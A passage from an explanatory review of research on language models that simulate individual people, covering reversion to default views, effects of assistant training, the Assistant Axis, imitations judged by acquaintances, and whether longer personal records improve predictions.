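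Other political answers don't fit reversion to a default. On whether the government should improve the living standards of the poor, the simulated answers had a standard deviation of 1.65 and the real ones 1.28. A pull towards a single default would have narrowed the spread. The simulations also supported government regulation of prices more than people did, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, but their support fell about twice as steeply from liberals to conservatives as real people's did.

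### Simulations that know too much

One of the 19 studies tested whether consumers understand charges such as resort fees. Participants chose the right definition from four options 51.75 percent of the time, while their simulations did so 99.88 percent of the time. In another study, the recommended way to solve a problem was to make a rough estimate from a few pieces of information. Only 59.4 percent of participants chose to do this, compared with all but one of the 1,323 simulations.

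The instructions had told the model to allow for human cognitive limits, uncertainty and biases. The records also included each person's answers to cognitive tests, which gave evidence that many of these people make mistakes. The model still gave correct answers. It is also hard to infer from a record which fees a person doesn't understand, because that depends on which ones they happen to have encountered. But a careful forecaster would still predict some wrong definitions, since about half of the real answers were wrong.

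Peng and colleagues' description of the simulations as "hyper-rational" doesn't fit all of their results. They tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option that applies if they do nothing, in two settings. The simulations showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment on organ donation, where the participants showed none, while only the participants showed the effect in a new experiment on green energy. A reminder to think about accuracy also made the simulations better at sharing true rather than false headlines, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on the participants.

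The model's default answers therefore partly reflect how people behaved in famous experiments. A simulation can show a published bias that the real person doesn't have, and fail to reproduce the same bias when the person shows it in a new setting. This is another reason to test simulations on questions that appear in neither the model's training data nor the person's record.

### Two different fallbacks in a personality test

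*Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, from November 2026, includes separate baselines for the population's answers and the model's own. Four models answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on posts averaging 867 words per user. The study used the answers to score each trait from 1 to 5 and compared that score with the user's real one.

The population baseline used scores drawn at random from a distribution based on more than 130,000 people who had taken an earlier version of the questionnaire online. In the other baseline, the models answered without seeing any posts. The table shows average errors for openness when the models answered one item at a time.

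| Source of the score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the population | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 without posts | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 with posts | 0.50 |
| Gemma without posts | 0.47 |
| Gemma with posts | 0.49 |

All the models beat the random draw, but so would always predicting the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw from the correct distribution has an average error √2 times as large as predicting the mean does. Predicting the mean should therefore give an average error of about 0.68 / 1.41 = 0.48, roughly the same as either model with the posts. Gemma did slightly better without the posts, so its low error is not evidence that it learned anything about the users.

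GPT-4's average error was 0.50, but it varied widely between users. It was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. A cautious forecaster who guessed close to the average would have sizeable errors at both ends. The typical user in this sample scored high, at 4.25, and GPT-4's small error for the top quarter means it gave those users scores above 4. Average trait scores in the reference population were only slightly above the midpoint of 3. GPT-4 thus seems to have portrayed most users as very open instead of returning to the population's average. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4 reverting to its own answers if those answers express high openness, but the errors alone don't establish that they do.

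The posts did help in some cases. When the models answered the whole questionnaire at once, posts reduced Llama's error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 and Mistral's for extraversion from 1.32 to 0.88. But the prompt without posts asked the model to answer "about yourself" instead of as the author's digital twin, so some of the improvement may come from this change of role.

In a further test, the models received a user's five real trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 beat the population baseline at both ends of the range for extraversion and neuroticism. The three smaller models mostly stayed close to the baselines at one end or the other. They often failed to express an unusual trait even when the prompt stated it, so inferring traits from someone's writing was not their only difficulty. All four models are far behind current ones, so these results are a poor guide to how often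 newer models revert.

### When a model writes the description

A model's default views can also enter before the simulation starts, if a model writes the description of the person. To study this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million fictional Americans. The first version used census data on age, sex, race and state. In the second, a model added facts such as education and occupation from fixed lists. The third added subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure interests. In the last, the model wrote a free-form description of the person from the census data.

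Li and colleagues then had models vote as these people in American presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and cast the votes, the results moved further left as the model supplied more of the description. With free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Census facts alone gave the result closest to the real one. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the real results were probably in the models' training data.

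The effect extended beyond politics. Simulated people with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper one, to value a liberal arts degree over a technical one, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could identify the direction of the drift but not whether it made the answers less accurate. They also tested six open models in different combinations as writers and voters, and found similar problems throughout. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so the default views, including their politics, depend on the model.

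The descriptions themselves are a likely cause. They became more positive as the models wrote more, with frequent words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. If a model also invents too many Democrats, a second model that simulates each person perfectly will still elect a Democrat everywhere. Improving the simulation cannot fix this, because the error is in the descriptions. Alternatively, long descriptions may distract the voting model from facts such as the person's state, so that its own leanings have more influence. Adding neutral text of the same length to the census facts would help distinguish between these explanations.

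For real individuals, the risk arises when researchers use a model to condense a record or fill its gaps. A model has far less room to invent when it summarises real answers than when it makes up a life, so the drift should be smaller. But it could still describe the woman who distrusts government as "a community-minded neighbour who values her privacy". If nothing in her record supports "community-minded", the next model will use an invented trait to predict her view of the cameras. Researchers can check by simulating the same people from the raw record and from the summary, and measuring whether the summary moves the answers towards the default.

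### What assistant training changes

Peng and colleagues name several possible sources of these leanings, including the text that models learn from and assistant training. Binz and colleagues compared models before and after assistant training, which they call post-training. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants see compound words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to indicate whether each one exists.

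Instead of having the models generate answers, Binz and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the response the participant actually made. If this probability is p, the score for that response is

−log p,

and lower scores are better. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Models therefore lose heavily when they are confident in a response that the person didn't make.

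Suppose 60 percent of people press the left key and 40 percent press the right. A base model that predicts exactly these shares has an average log loss of 0.67, where lower is better. A tuned model that gives the left key a probability of 95 percent has a loss of 1.23. Accuracy would not show this difference, because both models give the left key the higher probability and so would both be scored as right 60 percent of the time.

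Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Models trained to follow instructions were worse than their base models at predicting people, by an average of 0.11 in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). The gap was 0.14 for models trained for step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for those that also process images. By convention, even 0.2 counts as a small effect, but the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison.

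The gap for instruction-tuned models also grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This means post-training now removes more of the base model's ability to predict people. Newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones, because the base models improved over the same period.

Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models' most likely response matched the human response less often than the base models' did. Post-training must therefore change which responses the models favour. Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the possibility that it merely makes outputs less random, as in the example of the two keys, but that alone would not make the most likely response less accurate. The drop in accuracy was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that training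 rewards the correct solution and overwrites the shortcuts people use. This would help explain the mega-study's overly rational simulations. It explains the near-perfect knowledge of fees less well, because a base model has probably read the definitions too.

They also tested whether personal information helps. Before the transcript, the models received a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. This had almost no effect on predictions (−0.02 to 0.02). The effect was just as small for base models, and in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

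This null result is weak evidence about richer records. The interviews contained no opinions or life stories, and most of the experiments were laboratory tasks. Each transcript also covers a whole session, so for most responses the model had probably already seen many of the participant's earlier choices, which may have made information about age or education redundant.

Post-training doesn't have to make models less like people. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on experiments from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better than it did before fine-tuning, by 0.28. The effect of post-training therefore depends on what it rewards. But this improvement did not carry over to the mega-study, where Peng and colleagues used Centaur to simulate individuals and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model, the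 prompt format or the unfamiliar tasks could be responsible.

Binz and colleagues' results make assistant training a plausible cause of reversion, but their measure covers only how well a model predicts people. A model can get worse at this without moving towards any particular set of views.

### Where the default assistant lies

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, looks for such a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers wrote instructions for 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each character, each model answered 240 questions under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 responses. Another model checked whether the responses were in character.

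The researchers averaged the activations over the suitable responses to get a list of numbers for each character, called a role vector. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to professional ones, such as a consultant or a reviewer.

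They also recorded the models' activations when the instructions named no character or told the model to answer as itself. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme characters along the main direction, the default activation lay 0.03 from one end, next to the consultants and reviewers. On the other leading directions it was closer to the middle, at least 0.27 from either end. The Assistant Axis is the default activation minus the average of the role vectors, and it points in much the same direction as the main direction.

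In Gemma, the only model studied that had a public base version, the main directions were nearly identical before and after assistant training. The training seems to place the model at one end of a range of characters it had already learned. The researchers also steered the models by changing their activations directly. They chose characters close to the default, such as a lawyer, which the models often played while still calling themselves an AI. Steering slightly away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on the character fully, while steering harder often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

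This shows that the default has a measurable position and that moving away from it affects role-play, but not that simulated individuals are pulled towards it on unfamiliar questions. The study's characters are types, not real people with records, and it didn't compare questions that a record answers with questions that it doesn't. The axis may also have little to do with opinions. Calm, methodical people disagree about street cameras, so a model could stay at the assistant end and still give the woman's answer, or move far from that end and give the wrong one.

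### An experiment that would show the pull

A direct test would vary how familiar a question is while keeping the person and the question the same. Researchers would choose questions that have a closely related answer in the person's record, and on which the answers of the empty persona, the human average and the person's group all clearly differ from one another. They would simulate each person once with the full record and once with the related answers replaced by other answers of similar length from the same person.

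Suppose the simulation gives 59 when the woman's record includes an earlier answer about cameras. If removing that answer moves the simulated answer towards 50, the model is falling back to the human average. A move towards 40 would suggest stereotyping, and a move towards 70 would suggest reversion to the default voice. The test should cover many people and items, including people like her neighbour, whose real answer of 20 is on the other side of the average from the default.

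With an open model, researchers could also measure where the activations fall on the Assistant Axis in both conditions. If the axis is involved, removing the related answers should shift the activations towards the assistant end. Steering them slightly in the opposite direction should then reduce the move towards 70 and bring the simulated answers closer to the real ones, while steering equally far in a random direction should do neither. If steering along the axis changes only the tone of the answers, the axis doesn't cause the pull towards the default.

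Running the same test on the base model would help show where the default comes from. If removing the related answers moves the simulations towards 70 in the tuned model but towards 50 in the base model, the default comes from assistant training. If they move towards 70 in both, the model learned it in pretraining.

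## Keeping the style while losing the views

A simulation that answers in free text can get a person's style right or wrong and, separately, their substance. Style is what lets a reader recognize who wrote a text without knowing which position it takes, such as vocabulary, punctuation, sentence length and a habit of joking. Substance is the position, the reasons for it and what would change the person's mind. The woman who distrusts government would accept the street cameras, without enthusiasm, because of the two-day limit. Suppose she also writes in short, dry sentences. Four invented replies show the possible combinations.

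| Style | Substance | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | "Gone after two days? Fine. I still wouldn't trust them with my bins." |
| Right | Wrong | "Gone after two days? Sure it is. I wouldn't trust them with my bins." |
| Wrong | Right | "While I have concerns about surveillance, the two-day limit makes the cameras acceptable to me." |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Cameras play a valuable role in keeping our community safe." |

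The first two replies differ by only a few words, but one accepts the cameras and the other refuses them. Anyone who knows her could tell that the third isn't hers, but it would be more useful to a town council than the second.

Style and views need separate tests. Blind attribution tests style by asking readers who know her writing whether she wrote a text. The texts should all take the same position, or readers may recognize her by her views. To test views, researchers put the same new question to the woman and her simulation and compare the answers. Judges should work from plain summaries of the position, reasons and conditions, so that the wording can't sway them. To find out what would change her mind, researchers can also vary the condition, for instance by keeping the footage for a year, and check whether both answers change. Each test needs a human baseline. For attribution, it is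 how often friends recognize her real texts, and for views, how closely her own answers match when she is asked again.

### The model of Daniel Dennett

An early experiment on the philosopher Daniel Dennett resembled the first test. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and had their fine-tuned GPT-3 answer each one four times, without selecting the best answers. Participants saw the five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

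The experts picked Dennett's own answer 51 percent of the time, which was well above chance but below the 80 percent the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48 percent. Ordinary participants, who only had to tell which answer came from a human philosopher, were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

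The experts scored 51 percent when choosing among five answers, one from Dennett and four from the model. Their errors average about 12 percent for each machine answer, so they chose Dennett's answer roughly four times as often as the average machine answer. If that ratio held with only two answers to choose from, they would be right about 81 percent of the time. The typical machine answer was therefore much less convincing than the 51 percent score suggests, but with four attempts at each question, the model often produced one that the experts chose over Dennett's.

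The experiment doesn't measure how often the model's answers matched Dennett's views. Experts could judge answers by both wording and argument, and we can't tell from their choices which they relied on. They may have picked a machine answer because it sounded like Dennett, even though he didn't hold the view it expressed, and the model did produce answers in his style that he would not have endorsed. They may also have recognized the real answer by a turn of phrase, even if the machine answers stated his view correctly. Dennett had also written about minds, free will and religion for decades, so many of the questions were probably familiar.

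### Imitations that fool friends

Later studies imitated ordinary people rather than a famous philosopher, with their acquaintances as judges. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people from their private messages. Another 114 people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or an imitation of that person, then judged which it was and rated how human their partner seemed, from 1 to 7. Some conversations began with general topics that required little personal knowledge, and others with personal topics, such as a favourite holiday.

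| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

A "memory" system that looks up relevant events in the person's old messages improved the ratings on personal topics but barely changed how often acquaintances mistook the imitation for their friend. Fine-tuning mattered much more, and allowed a small model to outperform a far more capable one. The prompted models were recognizable as imitations because their messages were too polished and enthusiastic.

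Shi and colleagues use general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, to test style. That is a question of opinion, but an acquaintance who doesn't know the person's opinion can only judge how the reply expresses it, and the researchers didn't ask the 12 people what they would have said. The fine-tuned models also sometimes changed their opinion in the middle of a conversation, which the researchers count as a problem with conversational flow.

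Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested a system that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of that person's messages. In each of ten rounds, a judge who was a friend or colleague of the researcher chatted with the system and with another friend, both pretending to be the researcher. The judges picked the system as the real researcher seven times. In another 20 rounds, the system was compared with the real researcher, and the judges picked the researcher 13 times. With so few rounds, both results are compatible with guessing.

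This game is designed to leave out most of the substance. The players discuss how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper or how to stop a runaway train, and they may not ask personal questions unrelated to the topic. That makes it a good test of manner, but a system could win without knowing any of the researcher's views.

Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a study called the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how plausibly each came from one volunteer. Fine-tuned models were better at the volunteer's everyday chat style, while models that retrieved old messages were better at personal opinions and preferences. This is direct evidence that a model's skill at imitating someone's style can differ from its skill at reproducing their views. However, the study covered only one volunteer, and the acquaintances judged what the volunteer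 would plausibly think, which may differ from what the volunteer does think.

### Scoring the views separately

Fine-tuning can make a simulation match a person's style better but their views worse. For *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews and advice to strangers on Reddit. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reproduce the responses, usually from a short profile of each person. They tested it on later posts it had not seen, using a second model to compare the main points of each simulated response with those of the real one.

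Training the model to imitate people made it worse at predicting what they would say. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 6.5 on average, compared with 9.5 without the training. All the scores are low because the comparison penalizes every point that a response omits or adds. Wu and colleagues read the responses and found that the trained imitator captured people's tone well but often took the opposite side, though the evidence on tone is only their impression.

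This probably happens because training rewards the model for predicting each word of the real response. Nearly every word carries some style, while the position may depend on very few. The first two invented replies, for example, are nearly identical apart from "Fine" and "Sure it is". A model that learns to produce the rest will score well on this measure even if it picks the wrong phrase.

Wu and colleagues also had 111 people write their own reply to a Reddit post and then rate how similar the simulated replies were to theirs. This comes close to the second test, since the people themselves judge the match. But a single overall rating combines position and tone, so a reply in a familiar tone could get a good rating even if it expressed a somewhat different view.

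*TwinVoice* concludes that models mimic surface style well but fail to keep opinions stable. Its results conflict with this, since models do best on items that depend on vocabulary or consistent opinions, and worst on items that depend on tone or memory. The results are better evidence than the conclusion, but they don't settle whether models can keep a person's opinions stable. The labels describe which cues an item contains, and an item can have several. When a judge model scored the generated replies from 1 to 5, it gave each reply one score for opinion, logic and style together. The results do suggest that style is not a single skill, since the models handled a person's vocabulary better than their tone.

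Substance also includes how a person reacts to disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) takes real conversations in which people had told a chatbot their position, and compares their next message with a simulated one. Whether the chatbot challenged or endorsed that position affected the main simulator, a GPT model, far less than it affected real users. The simulator mostly disputed incorrect claims, and sometimes corrected the position it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. Similarly, HugAgent's models often failed to recognize when a new condition would change someone's mind.

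*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a similar tendency towards correct answers in simulations of the Twin-2K-500 participants. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a number that tends to pull their guesses towards it. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, whatever number was shown, for between 93 and almost 100 percent of the simulated people. A reply that begins "no idea, 54?" might match the style of someone who would have guessed 30.

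No published study appears to have run both tests on the same simulated people. Separate scores can't show how often a simulation keeps a person's style while losing their views. Suppose 60 percent of simulated replies pass for the person's own and 50 percent take the right position. The share that sound right but take the wrong position could then be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. Zhang and Ma come closest to having the necessary data, because they simulated members of one panel on both questionnaires and free text. But they report the two parts separately, so it is unknown whether the simulations that wrote most like a person also answered the questionnaires most like that person.

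### Whether the style survives

A simulation can keep a person's style while losing their views only if it can reproduce the style, and models often can't do this for ordinary writers. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a new review in that person's style, about a different kind of product. They repeated this for 100 reviewers, chosen because their writing was especially consistent. They measured style with a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, which are usually close together for texts by the same author. An imitation counted as successful if it was close enough to the samples to pass as the same author's work.

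| Text compared with a reviewer's own | Average distance | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Another review by the same person | 0.197 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| A review by a different person | 0.371 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

The distances between human reviews are averages for a larger pool of reviewers. Except for Gemini, the models in the table wrote reviews that were further from those of the person they were imitating than a random other reviewer's would be. The same was true of GPT-5.2 Pro. Most models' reviews also clustered apart from the human ones, so these models were writing mainly in their default voice. This measure can pick up differences that human readers would miss, so readers may judge the imitations less harshly.

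Gemini did better largely by copying. With a simple prompt, it reproduced 743 sentences word for word from the samples, and it still reproduced 690 when the instructions strongly discouraged copying. The reviewers themselves repeated only 58 sentences between one set of their reviews and another. One sentence Gemini copied was "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", which the reviewer had written about a different product. Copying preserves the person's style but applies an old opinion to something they may never have tried.

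Attribution scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) has models write texts with specified content, after seeing either five samples of an author's writing or none. A classifier then picks the five most likely authors. The table shows how often those five included the correct author when GPT-4o wrote the text.

| | News | Emails | Reddit posts | Blogs |
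|---|---|---|---|---|
| No samples | 83.9% | 28.6% | 18.8% | 17.2% |
| Five samples | 86.6% | 59.7% | 27.1% | 39.4% |

The classifier usually identified the journalist even when GPT-4o had seen none of the journalist's writing, probably because each journalist tends to cover the same subjects. The increase in the classifier's accuracy when GPT-4o was given writing samples is a better measure of imitation. It was 31 percentage points for emails and 22 for blogs, but only 8 for Reddit posts and 3 for news.

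Zhang and Ma found nearly the reverse of the expected pattern in the free-text part of their study. Participants in an American panel had written about their memories of the pandemic. Four models were asked to write such memories in the role of each participant, using either demographic facts alone or those facts plus answers to a long questionnaire. With the questionnaire answers, all four models wrote texts that were closer to the human ones on five themes, including nostalgia, threat and social ties, though clear differences remained.

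The style improved much less. People mentioned more specific names, places and dates and used a less varied vocabulary than the simulations did. Longer records did not remove these differences, and they brought the grammar closer to the human texts for only one of the four models. People's texts also varied more in length, partly because the prompts had asked the models to aim for the average human length.

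In a smaller test, 42 Chinese students reviewed a film. The fuller record made the grammar more human in all four models, but its effect on the themes varied by model. With gpt-oss-120b, the fuller record moved the texts further from the human ones on all five themes.

A text's score on these themes doesn't show the writer's position. For nostalgia, for example, Zhang and Ma measured how close each text's meaning was to a list of related words, so someone who misses the quiet of the lockdowns could score much like someone who is glad it is over. The results therefore show that the simulations wrote about more of the right themes, but not whether they expressed the right views.

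Training a model on a large amount of one author's writing can make it imitate that author's style much better than prompting does. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing compared passages by expert human writers and by AI, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human passages when the AI was only prompted. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the readers preferred its passages for faithfulness to the author's style, with an odds ratio of 8.16, where 1 would mean no preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning reversed expert readers' preference for human writing. Both studies used literary authors with a substantial body of work, and the human passages were written by other writers imitating those authors.

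Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, attributes much of the failure of prompted simulations to assistant training, which suppresses the variety of voices that base models retain. Fine-tuning on the person's own texts can overcome this, but in *IMPersona* a model trained on only 500 examples passed for the person 25.4 percent of the time, barely more than prompted Claude at 25.0 percent.

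Getting the style right but the views wrong is therefore mainly a risk for simulations that are fine-tuned on a person's writing or copy from it. A simulation that works from a prompt is more likely to lose the style as well, and may even state the right view in the voice of an assistant.

### Why a familiar voice hides a wrong answer

Survey answers have almost no style, and a researcher who sees a simulated answer of 5 next to the person's real answer of 60 notices the error at once. When the simulated answer is free text on a question the person has never answered, a reader has no real position to compare it with and has to judge it by whether it sounds like the person.

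A friend of the woman would easily spot the wrong style in a simulated text but would hardly notice the wrong position, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the friend thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the woman would reject the cameras, and the simulation always rejects them. The friend starts with even odds that a text is really hers. A rejection multiplies those odds by 0.7, which lowers the probability from 50 to 41 percent. A stock phrase that appears in half of an assistant's texts but in only 2 percent of hers would instead multiply the odds by 0.04, which lowers the probability from 50 to about 4 percent.

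Caricature is especially hard to notice because it exaggerates something the friend knows to be true. If the friend expects the woman to be even more hostile to cameras than she is, a simulated refusal will sound more like her than her real answer. Something similar may have happened with the two questions where experts preferred a machine's answer to Dennett's.

When real people speak, their style helps identify them, and the views they express are usually their own. A simulation can copy a person's style while expressing views the person doesn't hold, and readers may still attribute those views to the person. Strangers are even more at risk of this mistake. In the Individual Turing Test, the imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, and a council official or market researcher who uses a simulation has usually never met the person it imitates.

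Developers may unintentionally make the problem worse if they improve a simulation by reading its replies and correcting whatever sounds wrong. They will remove the errors of style first, because those are the ones they can see. The errors of substance will remain, and readers will have less reason to doubt the replies. It would help to restate each reply in plain words before anyone judges it. For example, a friend might question the claim "She refuses the cameras even if the footage is deleted after two days", and the woman being simulated could correct it.

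## Whether more information or different training restores the person

Researchers could respond to all these failures by collecting longer records or by training models differently. There is a general argument that neither can work on unfamiliar questions:

1. Every record is finite, so people who would answer a new question differently could all have the same record.
2. The model therefore has to fill the gap with something from outside the record, which can only be what it learned about other people or its own default views.
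3. The result is an average, a stereotype, a caricature or a default, and never the person's own answer.

Finite records leave some answers open, but a model that uses knowledge of other people to fill them in doesn't have to make one of these four errors. Suppose again that people with records like the woman's average 35 on the camera question. A model that had learned this would answer 35. That number comes entirely from other people but is specific to her record, and it differs from the population's average (50), her group's average (40), the model's default (70) and the caricature (5). It would miss her real answer of 60 by 25 points, but no single guess would do better for everyone with her record.

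The argument therefore proves that some error is unavoidable, but not that simulations have to make the errors they do. How close they come to the best possible guess has to be measured. A model also doesn't have to guess, since it could decline to answer, or someone could ask the person.

### Information that is missing or unused

Ahn, Mao and Lee compared GPT-4.1's predictions in the mega-study when it had different amounts of information about each participant. The right-hand column shows how much of the person-by-item signal the model recovered, in percentage points of the variance in deviations. They estimate that 47.8 points were recoverable.

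| What the model received | De-meaned R² | Person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Empty persona | 0.10% | 0.21 |
| Demographic facts | 2.19% | 3.11 |
| Full record | 4.44% | 4.31 |

The full record doubled the de-meaned R², but 14 demographic facts alone recovered 72 percent as much of the person-by-item signal as more than 500 answers did. Part of the remaining gain came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, which the demographic facts did not predict at all. A summary of each participant's psychological traits recovered no more of the person-by-item signal than the demographic facts did.

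The finiteness of the record can't explain the whole shortfall, since the ridge regression reached 9.00 percent from the same records.

This doesn't settle whether the model lacked information or failed to use it. Suppose people who enjoy hard thinking tend to dislike a certain advertisement. The regression can estimate this connection from the other participants' answers. GPT-4.1 is given how much the woman enjoys hard thinking, but it can use that to predict her reaction only if it has already learned the connection. If it hasn't, a longer record of her life would not help, because the missing information is about people in general.

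A low score for the regression also does not prove that information is missing. A ridge regression adds up the separate effects of the answers, so it does not capture effects that depend on a combination of them. Another method might get well above 9 percent from the same records.

GPT-4.1-mini did much better on the ten policy items in Twin-2K-500 than on the 29 unrelated ones, but this difference is just as ambiguous. The records may contain nothing relevant to the 29 items. The difference could also come from training, because models were trained on a great deal of text about how party and ideology relate to policy views, and probably very little about how personality relates to the choices in a laboratory task.

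Running the regression separately on the two sets of items would help. If it did well on the 29 items, the records must contain something the language model missed. Researchers could also show the language model some other participants' records and their answers to the new question, which would remove the regression's advantage. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) takes a related approach with Twin-2K-500. Its system learns which survey answers to use for each kind of question and which way they should move the prediction.

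### Longer records in two household panels

In a June 2026 study, Kinzinger and Hartmann found much larger benefits from long records. They simulated 500 members of the German household panel with three open models and tested them on 183 questions. Each simulation started with 38 background facts, and they then added past answers in four equal batches. The table shows the results for Qwen 3 when the prompt contained the raw answers and the model reasoned step by step.

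| Record | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| 182 answers added | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| 364 answers added | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| 546 answers added | 0.753 | 0.565 |
| 728 answers added | 0.767 | 0.590 |

The correlation nearly doubled, and the final value is about three times that of the mega-study. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen 3 was 4.2 points more accurate with the background facts than with an empty persona, and 10.8 points more accurate with the full record. The records helped most where a generic answer would have been wrong. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the third of questions where the empty persona did worst, compared with 2.2 points on the third where it did best.

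The simulated answers also varied about as much as the real ones. When the spread is equal and the simulation gets the averages right, it has a smaller squared error than the item mean only if its correlation with the real answers exceeds 0.5. By this rough standard, Qwen 3 needed at least 546 past answers to be more accurate than predicting the average for everyone.

However, most of the test questions weren't very unfamiliar. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew them at random from the same pool as the record. They had removed near-duplicates, but for a test question about housing or work, the record would usually still have included others on the same subject. Only seven test questions (3.8 percent) concerned attitudes, values and personality. Many of the rest asked about people's circumstances, which are probably easier to infer from one another than an opinion about street cameras is to infer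 from distrust of government.

Jia and colleagues separated each person's record from the test questions more strictly in the Dutch panel. In one of their tasks, the record came from one-off surveys on particular topics, and the test questions came from later rounds of the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, politics and personality. GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right option for 47.8 percent of questions without any information about the person, 50.7 percent with background facts, and 52.1 percent with both background facts and a written profile of the person's past answers. Adding the most similar past answers raised this to 53.1 percent.

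The simulated population improved much more than the individual predictions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and real distributions of answers, which is 0 when they are identical, fell from 0.530 to 0.306. The two panel studies use different measures and models, so their gains are not directly comparable. But they suggest a long record helps most when the new question is on a subject the record already covers.

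### Richer descriptions that make people more alike

Adding detail can even bring simulated people closer together inside the model. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, call this persona manifold collapse. They invented people described only by age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. Each model answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes in the role of each person. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations into one list of numbers per person and measured the average distance between these lists.

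| Model | Age and gender only | Richest description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 72B, tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 |

The distances shrank by 55 to 59 percent in the tuned models and by 29 to 35 percent in the base models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that assistant training amplifies the collapse. But with the richest descriptions, the distances were about as large in the tuned models as in the base models. They shrank more in the tuned models because they were larger to begin with, when the descriptions gave only age and gender. If those early distances reflected exaggerated differences between old and young or men and women, some of the shrinkage was an improvement.

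Descriptions with the same attributes but very different lengths showed no steady decline, so prompt length alone does not explain the collapse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that richer descriptions made predictions worse. Simulated customers described by age and gender correctly predicted whether a marketing email would get a high or low response 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for those given detailed profiles written by GPT-5.2. However, this task tests the average reaction of an audience, and none of the profiles was based on a real person.

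In the German panel, which is better evidence about real records, the average spread of the simulated answers rose from 0.98 to 1.09 times the real spread as the records grew. So extra detail doesn't always make simulated people more alike. The effect may depend on whether the detail comes from a real person's answers or from a description that a model made up.

### Newer models and more reasoning

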